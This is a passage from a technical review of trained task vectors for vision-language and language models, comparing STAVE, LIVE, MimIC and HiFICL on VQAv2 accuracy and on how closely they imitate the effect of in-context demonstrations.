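Two vectors can add 26 points on VQAv2 largely because Idefics2 often has the right answer already but doesn't output it. Ding and colleagues compared the probabilities of all the words that begin an answer in the dataset. Without any vector, the correct word often ranked first among them, but the model almost never generated it because some word that wasn't an answer was more probable. LLaVA-Interleave, another vision-language model, had the same problem. For 99% of VQAv2 questions, its most probable next token was a formatting marker that opens a chat turn.

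Across seven trained models, the logit lens showed the correct first token ranked highest at some point in the last 40% of the layers, but not at the output, for 10% to 58% of test prompts. With STAVE, the models output that token for 73% to 95% of these prompts.

The two vectors have different effects when added separately. The context vector alone raised the share of VQAv2 prompts for which the correct word ranked first among the possible answers by 10 percentage points. The model still generated that word only 0.3% of the time, because it had no cue to answer. With only the readout vector, the model did answer, and using both vectors worked best. So the readout vector seems to supply mainly the format, which could account for much of the gain over a bare query.

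The context vector makes the answer depend more on the image. With the readout vector alone, Idefics2 answered "yes" to 45% of the yes/no questions whose correct answer was "no". Adding the context vector reduced this to 26%, while accuracy on the questions whose correct answer was "yes" stayed near 80%. When Ding and colleagues swapped in the wrong picture, the loss on the original answer rose more with the context vector than without it. Nearly all of the vector's benefit on yes/no questions comes from layers 12 to 15, where it also most increases the last token's attention to the image.

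Trained vectors can also specify a task precisely, though Ding and colleagues tested this only on language models. They used two tasks, naming the first item of a list and naming the last, which have identical prompts and the same type of answer. With the matching vectors, all five models answered both tasks correctly on all 200 test prompts. A vector that encoded only "answer with an item from the list" could not do this.

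### Imitation and fine-tuning

None of this shows that demonstrations produce similar vectors. STAVE learns from correct answers, and although half of its training prompts contain demonstrations, it isn't trained to reproduce their effect. One can reasonably object that this is fine-tuning on a very small scale, and the same objection applies to the tuned relation vectors. Yang and colleagues propose their trained vectors as a form of fine-tuning. With Llama 3.1 8B, a vector of 4,096 numbers reached 92.9% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 91.6% for a LoRA add-on twice that size.

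LIVE is better evidence about demonstrations, because Peng and colleagues also trained it without the correct-answer term, only to imitate the model's output when given 32 demonstrations. It then scored 54.8% on VQAv2 and 46.9% on OK-VQA, achieving 95% and 91% of the improvement that the demonstrations gave over a bare query. A shift that is the same for every question can therefore produce most of the accuracy gain from demonstrations on these datasets. LIVE beat the demonstrations only when it also learned from correct answers.

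Matching the output doesn't require matching the internal process, however. Peng and colleagues measured how each method shifted the hidden state at the first answer token, relative to a run on the query alone. On VQAv2, the shift from LIVE had a cosine similarity of 0.74 with the shift from 32 demonstrations. The similarity was 0.49 for Hendel and colleagues' extracted vector and −0.11 for the function vector. A vector extracted from demonstrations can thus reproduce their effect on the hidden state less closely than a trained one does.

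The similarity of 0.74 is hard to interpret without a control. Any vector that makes the model give a short answer might move the hidden state in a similar direction. Peng and colleagues do not report the similarity for a vector trained only on correct answers.

The results for MimIC also suggest that the match is partial. On VQAv2, Jiang and colleagues found that the distance between hidden states with and without 32 demonstrations, averaged over layers, was 43.0. LIVE reduced it to 33.8 and MimIC to 30.2. MimIC was more accurate than prompting with the demonstrations, even though 70% of the distance remained. Some of that distance may come from details of the particular demonstrations, which no fixed vector should reproduce. Comparing the hidden states from two prompts with different sets of 32 demonstrations would show how much of it does.

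Imitation can reduce accuracy. When Li and colleagues trained HiFICL to match the hidden states from a run with demonstrations, its VQAv2 score fell from 72.1% to 70.1%. Prompting with eight demonstrations scored only 66.2% in their experiments, so HiFICL was imitating a less accurate method. LIVE showed the opposite pattern, scoring just 41.6% when trained on correct answers alone. STAVE has far fewer trained parameters than LIVE and does well without imitation, so LIVE's small number of them can't explain the difference. The models and training settings differ too much to identify the cause.

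Some trained vectors adapt to one prompt format along with the task, and work poorly when demonstrations are put back into the prompt. With a single demonstration added, LLaVA-Interleave's caption score fell from 134.6 to 3.3 with MimIC and from 138.0 to 3.4 with HiFICL, but only from 138.8 to 133.9 with STAVE. When Ding and colleagues trained STAVE solely on prompts without demonstrations, its score also collapsed, from 135.2 to 11.3. Hojel and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding demonstrations changed little with MAE-VQGAN, as would be expected if a vector had the same effect as demonstrations.
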